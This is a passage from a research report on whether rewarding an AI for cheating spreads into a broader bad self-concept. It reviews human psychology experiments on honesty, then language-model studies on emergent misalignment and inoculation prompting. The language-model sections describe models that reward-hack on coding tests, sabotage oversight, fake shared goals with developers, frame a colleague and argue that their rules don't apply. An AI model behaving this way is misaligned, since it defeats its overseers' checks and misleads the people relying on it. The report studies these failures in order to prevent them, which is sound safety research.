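Another commenter asked what would correct imagined approval if it drifted from what is good. For example, if an AGI's imagined Hugh gradually became more tolerant of copied answers, the real Hugh might never find out. Byrnes replied that he had no plan for building such an AGI and was studying what brains can do in the hope of designing something useful.

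A third objection is that a very capable agent would plan around its own scruples. If your quickest route to work goes through a foul-smelling passage, disliking the smell gives you no reason to reject a mask that blocks it. An AGI that felt bad whenever it thought of itself as a cheat could likewise arrange not to have the thought. Byrnes's optimist answers a related worry by pointing out that pride can also involve foresight, so an AGI that cared about what sort of force it was in the world could notice its conduct gradually slipping and object. Byrnes thinks this shows the problem isn't hopeless in principle, although the AGI's other desires could still outweigh its pride in practice. The third AGI would have to notice that it had stopped thinking about itself whenever it opened a test file, and care enough to start again.

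## What experiments on people show

People are the only existing example of anything like the proposed AGI, so psychology experiments are an obvious place to look for evidence of self-concept credit. The ideal experiment would reward someone for one act, measure whether their view of their own character had changed, and then observe how they behaved in an unrelated situation. Psychologists have studied each of these steps, but they often combined the reward with a comment about the participant's character. Such a comment brings the self-concept to mind, which a reward without comment from a grading script doesn't.

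### Praising the act or the person

The closest test, by Joan Grusec and Erica Redler (1980), is about kindness. In *Attribution, Reinforcement, and Altruism*, they had children win marbles and give some to poor children. The experimenter praised some children for the act, telling them that giving was a nice and helpful thing to do. She told others that they were the kind of person who likes to help. Children who received either kind of praise later donated more than children who received none.

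The two kinds of praise differed in how well their effects carried over to new situations. In one of the studies, according to the parenting site Artful Parent, 256 children aged five, eight and ten got a new, unrelated chance to share two weeks later. Eight-year-olds shared more if the experimenter had praised them as people. Five-year-olds showed no lasting benefit from that kind of praise. For ten-year-olds, both kinds worked about equally well.

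The psychologist Adam Grant suggests that children of about eight may be starting to form firm ideas of who they are. That fits the credit rule quite well. Praise for the person rewards the child while the self-concept is highly active. Praise for the act leaves the child to connect the act to the self-concept, and perhaps ten-year-olds do this while eight-year-olds mostly don't. If so, the ten-year-olds are the nearest human parallel to an AGI that gets a reward for cheating and thinks of itself as a cheat without anyone calling it one. But this explanation is a guess made after the fact. Ten-year-olds might simply be better at working out that adults who like one kind of sharing will like another.

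Rosemary Mills and Grusec followed this up in 1989 with eight- and nine-year-olds, measuring how the children saw themselves as well as how much they shared. Praise improved both when it mentioned a trait and neither when it didn't. So a few words from an adult can change a child's self-concept as well as conduct, but at this age approval of the act alone didn't seem to be enough.

In *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior* (1975), Miller, Brickman and Bolen repeatedly told one group of fifth graders that they were neat and tidy people, and another group that they ought to be. The first group improved much more at not littering and at cleaning up after others. In another study, second graders who repeatedly heard that they were good at math, or that they were motivated to do well, improved more than children who heard that they should do well. According to a Macmillan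 textbook summary, the final tests came several weeks after the first ones.

The math study also had a group that received only reinforcement for solving problems, and that group did well too. So a teacher who only wants children to do more math can get that without saying anything about their character. The study doesn't show whether those children came to think of themselves as good at math, or whether they worked harder at anything else.

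Material rewards can make a good act less common. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) gave one group of 20-month-olds a toy each time they helped an adult pick up a dropped object. When the toys stopped, these toddlers helped less than toddlers who had received only praise or no response.

The update rule doesn't predict this. Suppose a toddler's enjoyment makes helping worth 1, and getting a toy adds another 1. The value of helping climbs towards 2 while the toddler gets toys and falls back towards 1 when they stop, but it never drops below 1. Something else must have changed, perhaps the way the toddlers thought about helping. If they had come to see it as a way of getting toys, they would see no point in helping without them. An AGI that saw its reward as payment might likewise lose interest in cheating once the payment stopped, whereas one that had come to like being a cheat would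 not.

Praising the person can also encourage cheating. UC San Diego's *Kids Praised for Being Smart Are More Likely to Cheat* describes an experiment in which 300 three- and five-year-olds in China played a guessing game with hidden cards. Children told "You are so smart" were more likely to peek at the cards than children told they had done very well this time. Nobody had rewarded them for cheating or called them cheats. They may have cheated to keep looking smart. An AGI that valued being a brilliant programmer could copy test answers for the same reason, even if it had no liking for cheating.

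### Does a child who cheats once cheat everywhere?

If cheating came mainly from a self-concept, someone who cheats in one setting should also cheat in others. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested this on more than 10,000 American schoolchildren in *Studies in Deceit* (1928). One test closely resembled the date-conversion task. The researchers collected pupils' test papers, secretly recorded the answers, and handed the papers back with an answer key for the pupils to mark their own work. They counted any changed answer as cheating. In other tests, children could exaggerate their scores in athletic contests, peek during party games or get help with work they did at home.

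In Hartshorne and May's experiments, cheating on one kind of test only weakly predicted cheating on another, with correlations of roughly 0.2. The correlations were higher between tests that offered the same way of cheating in the same setting. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a set of specific habits rather than a single trait.

Roger Burton reanalyzed the data in 1963, using the more reliable tests, and found a general factor that accounted for roughly 35 to 43 percent of the variation. This sounds like a contradiction, but it mostly isn't. If six tests all correlate 0.2 with one another, the largest common factor accounts for

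(1 + 5 × 0.2) / 6 = 33 percent

of their total variation. If the tests had nothing in common, each would account for 17 percent. A weak tendency also becomes much easier to see when you average over many occasions. With the same correlation of 0.2, a child's average over ten tests would correlate with their average over ten others at

(10 × 0.2) / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 0.71

A long record of a child's behavior therefore predicts fairly well what the child will do next, though a single successful cheat does not. Burton still rejected the idea that children are either honest or dishonest.

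This pattern is consistent with reward for cheating mostly reinforcing particular tricks and, to a modest extent, the self-concept. But it would also appear if some children had stricter parents or cared more about their marks. Nobody in these studies varied the reward for cheating, so the correlations can't show that cheating in class made anyone more likely to cheat at a party.

### Lies that grow without a reward

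In *The brain adapts to dishonesty* (2016), Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues followed people as they lied repeatedly. Fifty-five participants looked at pictures of glass jars full of pennies and advised a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, on how much money each jar held. In some rounds, participants could earn more at the partner's expense by exaggerating. In others, exaggerating paid both of them, or paid the partner and cost the participant money. The researchers estimated the size of each lie by comparing the advice with what the same person said about the same jar when accuracy paid best.

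Lies that benefited the participant grew over 60 rounds. Lies that cost the participant money hardly occurred and didn't grow. In a second experiment with 25 people, participants also told lies that helped only their partner, with no gain or loss to themselves. They told these lies from the beginning, but only the selfish lies grew significantly.

Participants never learned how a round had turned out, and they were paid at the end for one round chosen at random, so no reward arrived after each successful lie. Simple reinforcement by reward, whether of the act or of a self-concept, therefore can't explain the growth in dishonesty.

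Brain scans of 25 participants suggest a different cause. In brain areas associated with emotion, mainly the amygdala, a selfish lie of a given size produced a weaker response later in the session than earlier. The more the response fell from one lie to the next, the more the following lie tended to grow. This resembles the AGI from the previous section whose shame faded with every unnoticed cheat.

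The growth in dishonesty may depend on how people are paid. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* reports an experiment in which dishonesty, if anything, tended to decline over time. The researchers suggest that participants, who earned money for every correct trial, got used to the money, and that this offset any fading of guilt. The decline was only a trend, so the two experiments don't flatly contradict each other, but together they make it risky to assume that each small cheat leads to a larger one.

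Garrett and colleagues also studied only one kind of lie. A participant who exaggerates by £10 and then by £15 is telling a bigger version of the same lie, which narrow credit could explain just as well if there had been a reward. Evidence of spillover would have to involve a different act. In a thesis on cheating for good causes, Halevy gave people an opportunity to cheat to increase a donation to charity. They later showed a greater tendency to cheat for their own profit, which she calls the spillover effect.

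Those participants could easily have thought of the first cheat as generous, so they could have cheated again without starting to like the idea of being a cheater. The first cheat may have made the method familiar, or made cheating again feel less serious. Halevy favors an explanation like the second, in which a good excuse weakens people's moral restraint.

### "Please don't be a cheater"

S, the trait concept in the AGI example, has a close counterpart in research on wording. In *When Cheating Would Make You a Cheater*, Bryan, Adams and Monin (2013) note that people often cheat a little while telling themselves that it doesn't make them dishonest. They suspected that the word "cheater" would make this harder than "cheating" would, because "cheater" describes a kind of person.

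In the first experiment, 53 people at Stanford thought of a number from 1 to 10 and received $5 if they said it was even. When the instructions mentioned "cheating", 52 percent claimed an even number, compared with 23 percent when they mentioned "cheaters". Most people think of odd numbers, and in a comparison group with no money at stake, about 19 percent gave an even one. So there was no sign that anyone in the "cheaters" group had lied.

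In the next two experiments, which were online, participants flipped a coin ten times in private and earned $1 for every head they reported. Guo, Liu and colleagues later repeated the third experiment in Japan with nearly eight times as many people, following a plan they had published in advance (*Stage 2 Registered Report*, 2020). The table shows the average number of heads reported, which should be about five if participants were honest.

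| Instruction | Bryan and colleagues, 99 people | Guo and colleagues, 768 people |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 6.31 | 5.33 |
| "Please don't cheat" | 6.22 | 5.22 |
| "Please don't be a cheater" | 5.23 | 4.86 |

The pattern was the same, but the difference between the two warnings shrank from 0.71 standard deviations to 0.22. There was also less cheating to prevent. Assuming everyone flipped five heads and five tails, the Americans who saw no warning misreported about a quarter of their tails, while the Japanese who saw no warning misreported about 7 percent.

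Guo and colleagues considered whether the noun worked only because it sounds odd in Japanese and attracts attention. In a second experiment with 800 people, they had some participants identify the exact wording of "don't cheat" before they began. This didn't reduce cheating, which counts against the attention explanation. Still, more than a third of the people who signed up for each experiment weren't in the analysis, mostly because they finished too quickly to have flipped the coins properly.

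Savir and Gamliel ran another replication in Israel, and their combined estimate of the effect was 0.17. FORRT's *When cheating would make you a cheater*, an entry in a database of replications, counts both attempts as successes. That is fair for the direction of the effect, but the original effect size is badly misleading.

A similar claim about voting has held up less well. Bryan and other colleagues reported in 2011 that asking people about being "a voter", instead of about voting, raised turnout. Alan Gerber and colleagues found no such effect in a larger field experiment in 2016, and the two groups have since disagreed about whether the conditions were comparable. More generally, *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research* examined 286 test results from 99 articles and found signs that many studies had gone unpublished and that few of the published findings would replicate. Small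 effects that hold up in large, preregistered tests are about the strongest evidence in this literature.

In the earlier example, an AGI that disliked cheats dropped the trick only if S was active enough. The noun "cheater" seems to affect people similarly, by making the concept harder to ignore while they decide rather than by changing what they think of cheats. The word reduced cheating. If people had merely started to see themselves as whatever the instructions named, as a pure version of self-perception theory might suggest, it should have increased cheating. People's feelings about the self-concept therefore matter as well as their beliefs.

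These experiments measured people's decisions but not what they learned from them. Bryan and colleagues raise the possibility that someone who reads "don't be a cheater" and cheats anyway might come to see themselves as a cheater and cheat more in the future, but they didn't test it. This is the human version of the AGI's problem. Under the credit rule, a label that discourages cheating also increases the self-concept's share of the credit if the cheating happens anyway and is rewarded.

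### When a good deed makes the next one less likely

Moral licensing is the idea that doing something good makes people feel entitled to behave worse afterwards. In a 2001 experiment, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller let some participants reject openly sexist statements. Those participants were then more willing to say that a job in a male-dominated field would suit a man better. If rewarded conduct always spread through the self-concept, rejecting the statements should have made them more egalitarian.

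Irene Blanken and colleagues (2015) combined 91 studies of moral licensing and estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) reanalyzed this evidence with methods that correct for unpublished null results and got an effect of about 0.18 or essentially none, depending on the method. Licensing may be real, but the effect is too small and uncertain to be strong evidence against spillover.

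Children may not show moral licensing. Tasimi and Young (2016) asked six- to eight-year-olds to think about their past behavior before giving them a chance to share. Thinking about their own good deeds made the children more generous, an effect Tasimi and Young call moral reinforcement.

To reconcile the two effects, Paul Conway and Johanna Peetz (2012) suggested that people who think about a good deed abstractly see it as part of their identity and try to live up to it, while people who remember the concrete details feel that they have done their share. If so, the same deed could lead to more good conduct or less, depending on how the person thinks about it. That would fit Byrnes's model, in which value attaches to thoughts rather than to events.

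It would be strange for an AGI to show licensing unless its programmers gave it something like Approval Reward. A person can feel that they have been good enough for one day because they care about being good. An AGI whose only reward came from a grading script would have no reason to track how good it had been, so rewarding it for honest work shouldn't make it feel entitled to cheat. It would also have had no guilt to restrain it in the first place, unlike the people in the penny-jar experiment, whose guilt faded.

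### Learning about rewards and learning about character

Leor Hackel, Bradley Doll and David Amodio (2015), in *Instrumental Learning of Traits versus Rewards*, tried to separate how rewarding a partner is from how generous the partner is, since the two usually go together. Participants repeatedly chose partners who shared points with them. If one partner has 100 points and gives away 20, while another has 10 and gives away 8, the first is more rewarding but the second is more generous. Someone who learned only from reward would always return to the first.

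Participants learned both how generous their partners were and how many points the partners gave. When participants later made decisions in a different context, they relied more on generosity than on points. The ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward-learning system, responded to surprises about both. Learning about generosity also involved brain areas that people use to form impressions of others.

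If people learn about themselves in the same way, someone who cheats could learn that copying answers brings rewards and, separately, that they are the sort of person who copies answers. Only the lesson about character would carry over to new situations. But Hackel and colleagues studied how people judge others, and learning that a partner is generous does not make the learner generous. The experiment also gives a reason to interpret brain scans cautiously, because activity in a reward area can reflect learning about a trait.

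In *Neural and Computational Processes Underlying Dynamic Changes in Self-Esteem*, Geert-Jan Will and colleagues (2017) studied how people learn about themselves. They led participants to believe that strangers had read their personal profiles. Participants then predicted whether each stranger would like them, saw the stranger's verdict, and regularly rated how good they felt about themselves. Their self-esteem followed a social prediction error, the approval they received minus the approval they expected, so it rose more after unexpected approval than after expected approval.

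So feelings about oneself can change through the same kind of error that drives learning from reward. However, the strangers judged the person, whereas a grading script tests code. Self-esteem is also a general feeling that needn't involve any particular trait, so someone could feel better about themselves after a successful cheat, for example because they felt clever, without liking the idea of being a cheat.

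In *Learning About the Self*, Jacob Elder, Tyler Davis and Brent Hughes (2022) gave 46 students feedback on individual traits. The traits came from a network that recorded which traits people think depend on which others. Closely linked traits had similar chances of positive feedback, so feedback on one helped predict feedback on its neighbors. The students learned from positive feedback but largely dismissed negative feedback. They also changed their self-ratings less for traits that had many implications for other traits.

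Believing that one is dishonest presumably affects many other beliefs about oneself, such as whether one is loyal, fair or a good friend. People are therefore probably slow to conclude that they are dishonest, both because the idea is unpleasant and because they would have to revise so many other beliefs. An AGI with nothing like shame in its reward function would have only the second reason to be slow.

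### Separating the reward from the label

The experiments are better evidence that self-concepts affect conduct than that rewards change self-concepts. Labels have an effect even without a reward, as the coin flippers showed, and the children who got reinforcement for math show that rewards work even when nobody mentions character. Most of the cases where a lesson clearly spread to a new kind of conduct involved praise, which both rewards and describes a person.

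A better test would give people an easy way to cheat in private and independently vary whether cheating earns a reward and whether the instructions use the word "cheaters". The researchers would then measure how participants see themselves and how they feel about that, and give them an unrelated chance to mislead someone for no gain.

The earlier arithmetic can be used to predict the result of this experiment. Suppose S is 0.1 active when nobody mentions cheaters and 0.5 active when somebody does, and that participants have no prior feelings about being a cheat. After enough rewarded cheats, the unrelated misdeed would have a value of 0.040 without the label and 0.167 with it. If cheating were never rewarded, both values would be zero, however firmly participants believed they were cheats. Real participants would mostly start out disliking the idea of being a cheat, so the label would also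 stop many of them from cheating. The researchers would then have to account for existing differences between those who still cheated and those who didn't.

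## What language-model experiments show, and how far they carry over

Researchers can fairly easily reward copies of one language model for the same cheat, describe the cheat differently to each copy, and compare how the copies behave in other situations. Nobody has yet run this experiment on people. Most of the language-model research is about emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves broadly after training on one narrow kind of misbehavior.

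Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They also trained a control model on the same insecure code, but this time the users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. The control model behaved normally in their tests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeats the team's original explanation that the control model's code makes sense without assuming that the assistant has bad intentions. Both models practiced the same act, so the difference seems to come from what the act implied about the agent.

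Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. Training on bad advice made one component much more active. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). Boosting this "misaligned persona" made the original model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made the corrupted models behave better. This component is the closest counterpart to S in these experiments.

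The same paper also tests real cheating. A version of OpenAI's o3-mini was trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with a weak grader, until it tried to cheat about 80 percent of the time. It scored 0 percent on the main test of broad misalignment, but the cheating had spread to other kinds of deception. The model sabotaged oversight in 32.8 percent of the scenarios that tempted it to, compared with 10.4 percent for a version trained with a stricter grader. It also more often gave confident answers to questions that needed tools it didn't have (27.1 percent against 17.3 percent).

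### Two results that disagree

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reports the clearest case in which learning to cheat changed a model's character. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic first told a model about some exploits, either with hints in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents (invented articles and blog posts) that mentioned them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' goals, although it had not been rewarded for any of this.

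A second team got almost the opposite result in 2026. They trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, by reinforcement learning alone on a large and varied set of coding tasks. Nobody told the models about the exploits. Both learned to cheat often, including on tasks unlike their training tasks, and GPT-OSS frequently wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Yet they scored close to zero on MacDiarmid's misalignment tests, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training too.

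The team concluded that the models had learned a set of strategies. In an unfamiliar task, the models usually tried the first exploit they thought of and gave up if it failed. A model with a general drive for reward should have kept looking. So even R, the liking for unearned passes, seems to have been weak.

The team then tried to provoke broad misalignment by adding a prompt, partway through training, stating that reward hacking was evil and that the model must never do it. Cheating dipped briefly and then recovered, and misalignment still didn't appear. The new instruction never came up in the transcripts they read. That fits the credit rule, under which reward can reinforce a label only if the label is in the learner's thoughts.

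They considered several explanations for the difference from Anthropic's result:

- The models lack the kind of personality that cheating can corrupt. But both became broadly misaligned when the team fine-tuned them on supplied examples of misbehavior.
- The exploits were too varied. A model that needs only a few memorized exploits might come to see itself as a cheat, while one that needs many might learn a separate strategy for each.
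- Nearly all the tasks were software engineering, so the lessons stayed there.
- The reinforcement learning was too short, or differed in some technical detail.
- The models never read synthetic documents about cheating. Such documents might teach a model to see all exploits as a single trait that goes with malice. But MacDiarmid's models also became misaligned when they got prompt hints instead.

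The variety explanation fits poorly with the earlier calculation, in which practicing ten tricks moved credit towards what they had in common. The document explanation matters more for the self-concept, because reward can't add value to a trait the learner has no concept of.

Unpublished failures could also make emergent misalignment from reward hacking look more common than it is. One reader of the team's results knew of several private attempts to produce it by teaching models to reward hack, all of which had failed.

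### A mixed replication

Working for the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated Anthropic's experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). They used four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and either prompt hints or about 70,000 synthetic documents. The models learned to cheat in most settings, but the misalignment was inconsistent. The table shows some of the more misaligned runs. In the colleague test, the model works as a trading assistant and can expand its own role by falsely claiming that a human manager broke a rule. The open-ended questions come from Betley and colleagues.

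| Model and source of knowledge | Overall misalignment | Frames a colleague | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 3.5% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt hints | 6.4% | 27% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20b, prompt hints | 4.1% | 4% | 1.3% |

Most of the misconduct came in scenarios where the model had something to gain. If reward had strengthened a general liking for being bad, you would expect it to show up in the open-ended questions as well. This is only weak evidence against a change of character, because those questions may not detect such a change well in small open models. Even fine-tuning on insecure code barely changed Olmo 32B's answers to them.

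The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned, before any reinforcement learning. When GPT-OSS 120b got both documents and hints, it learned to cheat but became less misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment scores for identical answers shift substantially with the judge. Golechha and colleagues replaced Anthropic's judges because those judges had counted gibberish and philosophical discussion as misalignment.

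They suspect that emergent misalignment happens when a model generalizes from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". This is nearly the argument for self-concept credit. They add that many open models have a weak sense of self, and some struggle to name themselves, so giving a model a definite character before it learns to cheat might lead to more misalignment.

### Rewarding a model for acting out of character

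In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger report an experiment that bears on this prediction. They trained GPT-OSS 20b to follow a constitution whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, then rewarded it for breaking those rules.

In one experiment, models were rewarded for giving harmful answers to requests in a particular format. Without character training, the share of harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps. The models with character training reached 60 percent in the same number of steps and had roughly caught up after 120. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, these models reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The model without character training did so in only 34 percent of its harmful answers.

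Character training didn't stop the models from learning to misbehave, but it made them more likely to describe the act as permitted. This resembles the AGI that copied test answers while thinking of it as "reading the requirements closely". Under the credit rule, the reward would then strengthen the excuse, not the idea of being a bad agent. Consistent with this, after the models had learned to misbehave, lying on a separate honesty test barely rose in those with character training, compared with the model without it. This result gives no sign that a stronger sense of self makes the damage spread further.

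The rewards did weaken some of the character. They often reduced a preference for America that the constitution had also taught, although the rewarded acts were unrelated to that preference. This could mean that the rules are linked as parts of one character, or it could be ordinary forgetting.

The effects of rewarding good conduct can also spread to other situations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the same training except for 5 percent of the computation, which for one model went to health conversations with rewards for traits such as truthfulness. That model did better than the other on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of cheating on code. However, the graders scored those traits directly, which is closer to praising a child for honesty than to running a date-conversion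 script. Across OpenAI's models, the average correlation between different alignment tests was about 0.11, lower than the 0.2 between Hartshorne and May's honesty tests for children.

### Changing the description of the cheat

The most informative method for separating the act from the self-concept is inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction saying that the bad behavior is acceptable or wanted, then remove it afterwards. MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model that reward hacking was fine in this setting. It still learned to hack, but showed much less broad misalignment. The act and the reward were the same, so the spread must have depended on how the model understood the act. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (Riché, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) connects this success to how the model perceives itself. The result also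 fits the earlier example, in which heavy pressure to pass gave the AGI less reason to conclude that it was a cheat.

The description apparently has to be present while the model is being rewarded for cheating. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to instill it beforehand. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws, and the model came to defend this view even in hostile debates. Then they rewarded it for cheating on 103 coding problems. It became more misaligned than models trained without the documents or an inoculation prompt, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined scale across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for those models. Models with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

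Jose and Stastny think the documents were too weak to break a link between cheating and misalignment that the model had learned from ordinary text. To check that documents could create a new link, they trained another copy of the model on documents saying that reward hackers favor consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone, but together they made the model's moral reasoning clearly more consequentialist.

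The credit rule suggests another reason the prompt worked and the documents didn't. The prompt was in the model's context every time a reward arrived. The belief from the documents was more like a stored fact, which doesn't affect credit unless something brings it to mind.

Inoculation isn't reliable, however. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from it, and in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), it suppressed cheating only partially and inconsistently. It may also hide misbehavior instead of removing it. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. The model seemed fine without that prompt but gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the prompt was present.

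They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when 90 percent of the training data was insecure code. When a prompt asked for the answer in a coding format, the rate was 25 percent. They also trained a model on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish, and it misbehaved when someone mentioned being bored on a fishing trip but not on a road trip.

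*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (November 2026) reports that, after inoculation prompting, prompts bring the trained behavior back more strongly when they put the model in an internal state similar to the one it was in during training. Similar wording predicts this less well. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (November 2026), Africa and Holmes replaced the English inoculation instruction with an invented token that ordinary users can't type. This worked on reward hacking but failed on sycophancy and harassment, and where it worked, it hid the behavior instead of removing it.

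Conditional misalignment makes the Kimi and GPT-OSS result harder to interpret. The team ran some tests in which the models acted as agents, but questions more like the training tasks might have revealed a change that the standard questions missed.

### Why the broad lesson comes easily

A model that learns a broad lesson from its training data could have learned a narrow one instead. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues got a model to learn only the narrow behavior by penalizing changes elsewhere. Puri and Prakash, summarizing this work in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), write that the broad solution fits the training data better than the narrow one for a given size of change to the model's parameters, and that it holds up better when disturbed.

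The cheat example shows why this can happen. Three sets of weights on the trick, the unearned pass and the self-concept all give the rewarded thought a value of 1:

| Weights on T, R, S | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|
| 0.667, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

Spreading the credit takes the smallest total change, and gradient descent starting from zero converges to that solution. With the same total change as the first row, the trick-only solution would reach a value of only 0.816. Keeping S at zero therefore requires extra pressure, such as a penalty, or experience that separates S from the trick.

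In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for narrower solutions, but no strong run was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. They could also predict a model's scores on particular questions from its internal activity before fine-tuning. So the form that misbehavior takes seems to depend largely on what the model had already learned. Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects.

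### Characters learned from text

When training makes a language model more likely to act as a villain it has learned to imitate, the model becomes more likely to say anything that villain would say. A brain-like AGI wouldn't get its desires by imitating characters, so there is little reason to expect that rewarding it for cheating a few times would make it praise Nazis.

This difference also affects the reassuring results. One reader of the Kimi and GPT-OSS results suggested that recent text contains many coding agents that cheat but are otherwise decent, which gives a cheating model a milder character to imitate. The reader thought this might explain Kimi's behavior but probably not GPT-OSS's. If it does explain Kimi's lack of broad misalignment, that result is little evidence about an AGI that doesn't get its desires from text.

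The experiment on consequentialism carries over better, because a brain-like AGI could also learn from reading that two traits go together. Rewarding one trait could then add value to the other, if the thought of one activated the other. The link between similar internal states and the return of misbehavior should also carry over, since it is roughly what the overlap formula predicts. An AGI could therefore seem honest in casual conversation and still like being a cheat when its thoughts resembled those it had while copying answers.

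### Outputs made likelier, or thoughts made attractive

Most of these reinforcement-learning experiments changed the model's policy, meaning how likely it is to produce each output. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt a task several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so passing counts as 0.75 better than expected and failing as 0.25 worse (before some rescaling). If all eight pass, the difference is zero and learning stops. This comparison works much like the reward prediction error.

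But the method has no separate value function that learns to assign positive value to a thought. A model could become more likely to sabotage oversight without any part of it assigning positive value to sabotage and planning towards it. The experiments show that behavior can spread, but not that it would spread because a system had learned to assign positive value to a self-concept.

Reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers, are a closer match. The score is r = w·h, much like V = w·φ, where h is the network's final internal activity and w is a learned list of weights. Puri and Prakash trained two leading reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from one field, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer labeled as the better one. In tests across eight fields, one of them went from never preferring harmful advice to preferring it about 88 percent of the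 time after the medical training and over 95 percent after the financial training. The language model it was built on reached at most 71 percent on the same data. A control trained to prefer polite medical answers mostly kept preferring sound advice.

So a learned evaluator can generalize a preference even more readily than a language model does. But the generalization was weaker on more open-ended questions, where the same reward model preferred the harmful answer 17 percent of the time after medical training and 37 percent after financial training.

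The mechanism may not carry over. Training mainly changed the network's internal activity so that harmful answers lined up better with the weights w, which barely changed. In Byrnes's design, the world-model learns its concepts from prediction errors, so reward could cause a similar change only inside the value function, and only if programmers built that as a deep network. If the value function were a simple sum over concepts, reward would have to change the weights themselves, and the spread would depend on how active S was.

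### Supplied examples and the agent's own acts

In many of the most striking experiments, including those on insecure code, the model imitated answers that someone else had written. A brain-like AGI would learn from its own actions, so these results are weaker evidence about it than results from reinforcement learning. The difference seems to matter, since Kimi and GPT-OSS both became broadly misaligned from supplied examples but not from their own cheating.

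Learning from its own acts doesn't always protect a model from misalignment, though. Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning caused stronger misalignment than training on the same number of supplied examples. Wang and colleagues likewise made o3-mini broadly misaligned by rewarding bad advice, while the version that learned to cheat on code stayed at 0 percent misalignment. The kind of act may matter more than who produced it. Bad advice obviously hurts the user, whereas fooling a test can be learned as a technical trick.

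Dubiński and colleagues compared training on a model's own answers with training on another model's more directly in their trivia experiment. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original prompt about 12 percent of the time when it learned from its own wrong answers, compared with about 22 percent when it learned from another model's. Training on its own answers also eliminated misalignment under prompts that were only similar to the original. The benefit varied between models, but it suggests that estimates of misalignment based on supplied examples may be too high for a brain-like AGI.

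### Training that ends

A language model's training usually stops before anyone tests it. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, a run normally lasted 24 steps, and misalignment stayed flat once the model cheated nearly every time, because it had almost nothing left to learn from. A brain-like AGI would keep meeting new situations, and some of them could lower the value of the self-concept.

Further training can reduce misalignment in language models. OpenAI brought a misaligned GPT-4o back to 0 percent misalignment with 120 examples of secure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that such quick recoveries in its own experiments came largely from differences in answer length. When the lengths were matched, models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned. Some misalignment can also survive further training. After training GPT-4o on 10,000 ordinary helpful examples, Dubiński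 and colleagues still got misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time with a coding prompt, about ten times the rate without it.

For a brain-like AGI, this makes a permanent change of character after a few cheats less likely, but ordinary honest work would undo the change only if it brought the self-concept to mind. Short experiments could also overstate how long the effect lasts. In the earlier example with varying thoughts, the weight on S peaked after about twenty rewards, so a researcher who tested the AGI then would find its liking for being a cheat at its strongest.

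## Designing a value function so self-model features cannot absorb reward

So far in this report, the self-concept's share of the credit has depended on what the AGI happened to be thinking when the reward arrived. Programmers could instead change what the value function receives, how it updates or which reward trains it, so that a reward for cheating never adds value to "I am someone who cheats". Nobody has built a brain-like AGI with any of these designs, so the worked numbers extend the earlier example, and almost all the experiments were run on language models.

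### Hiding the self-concept

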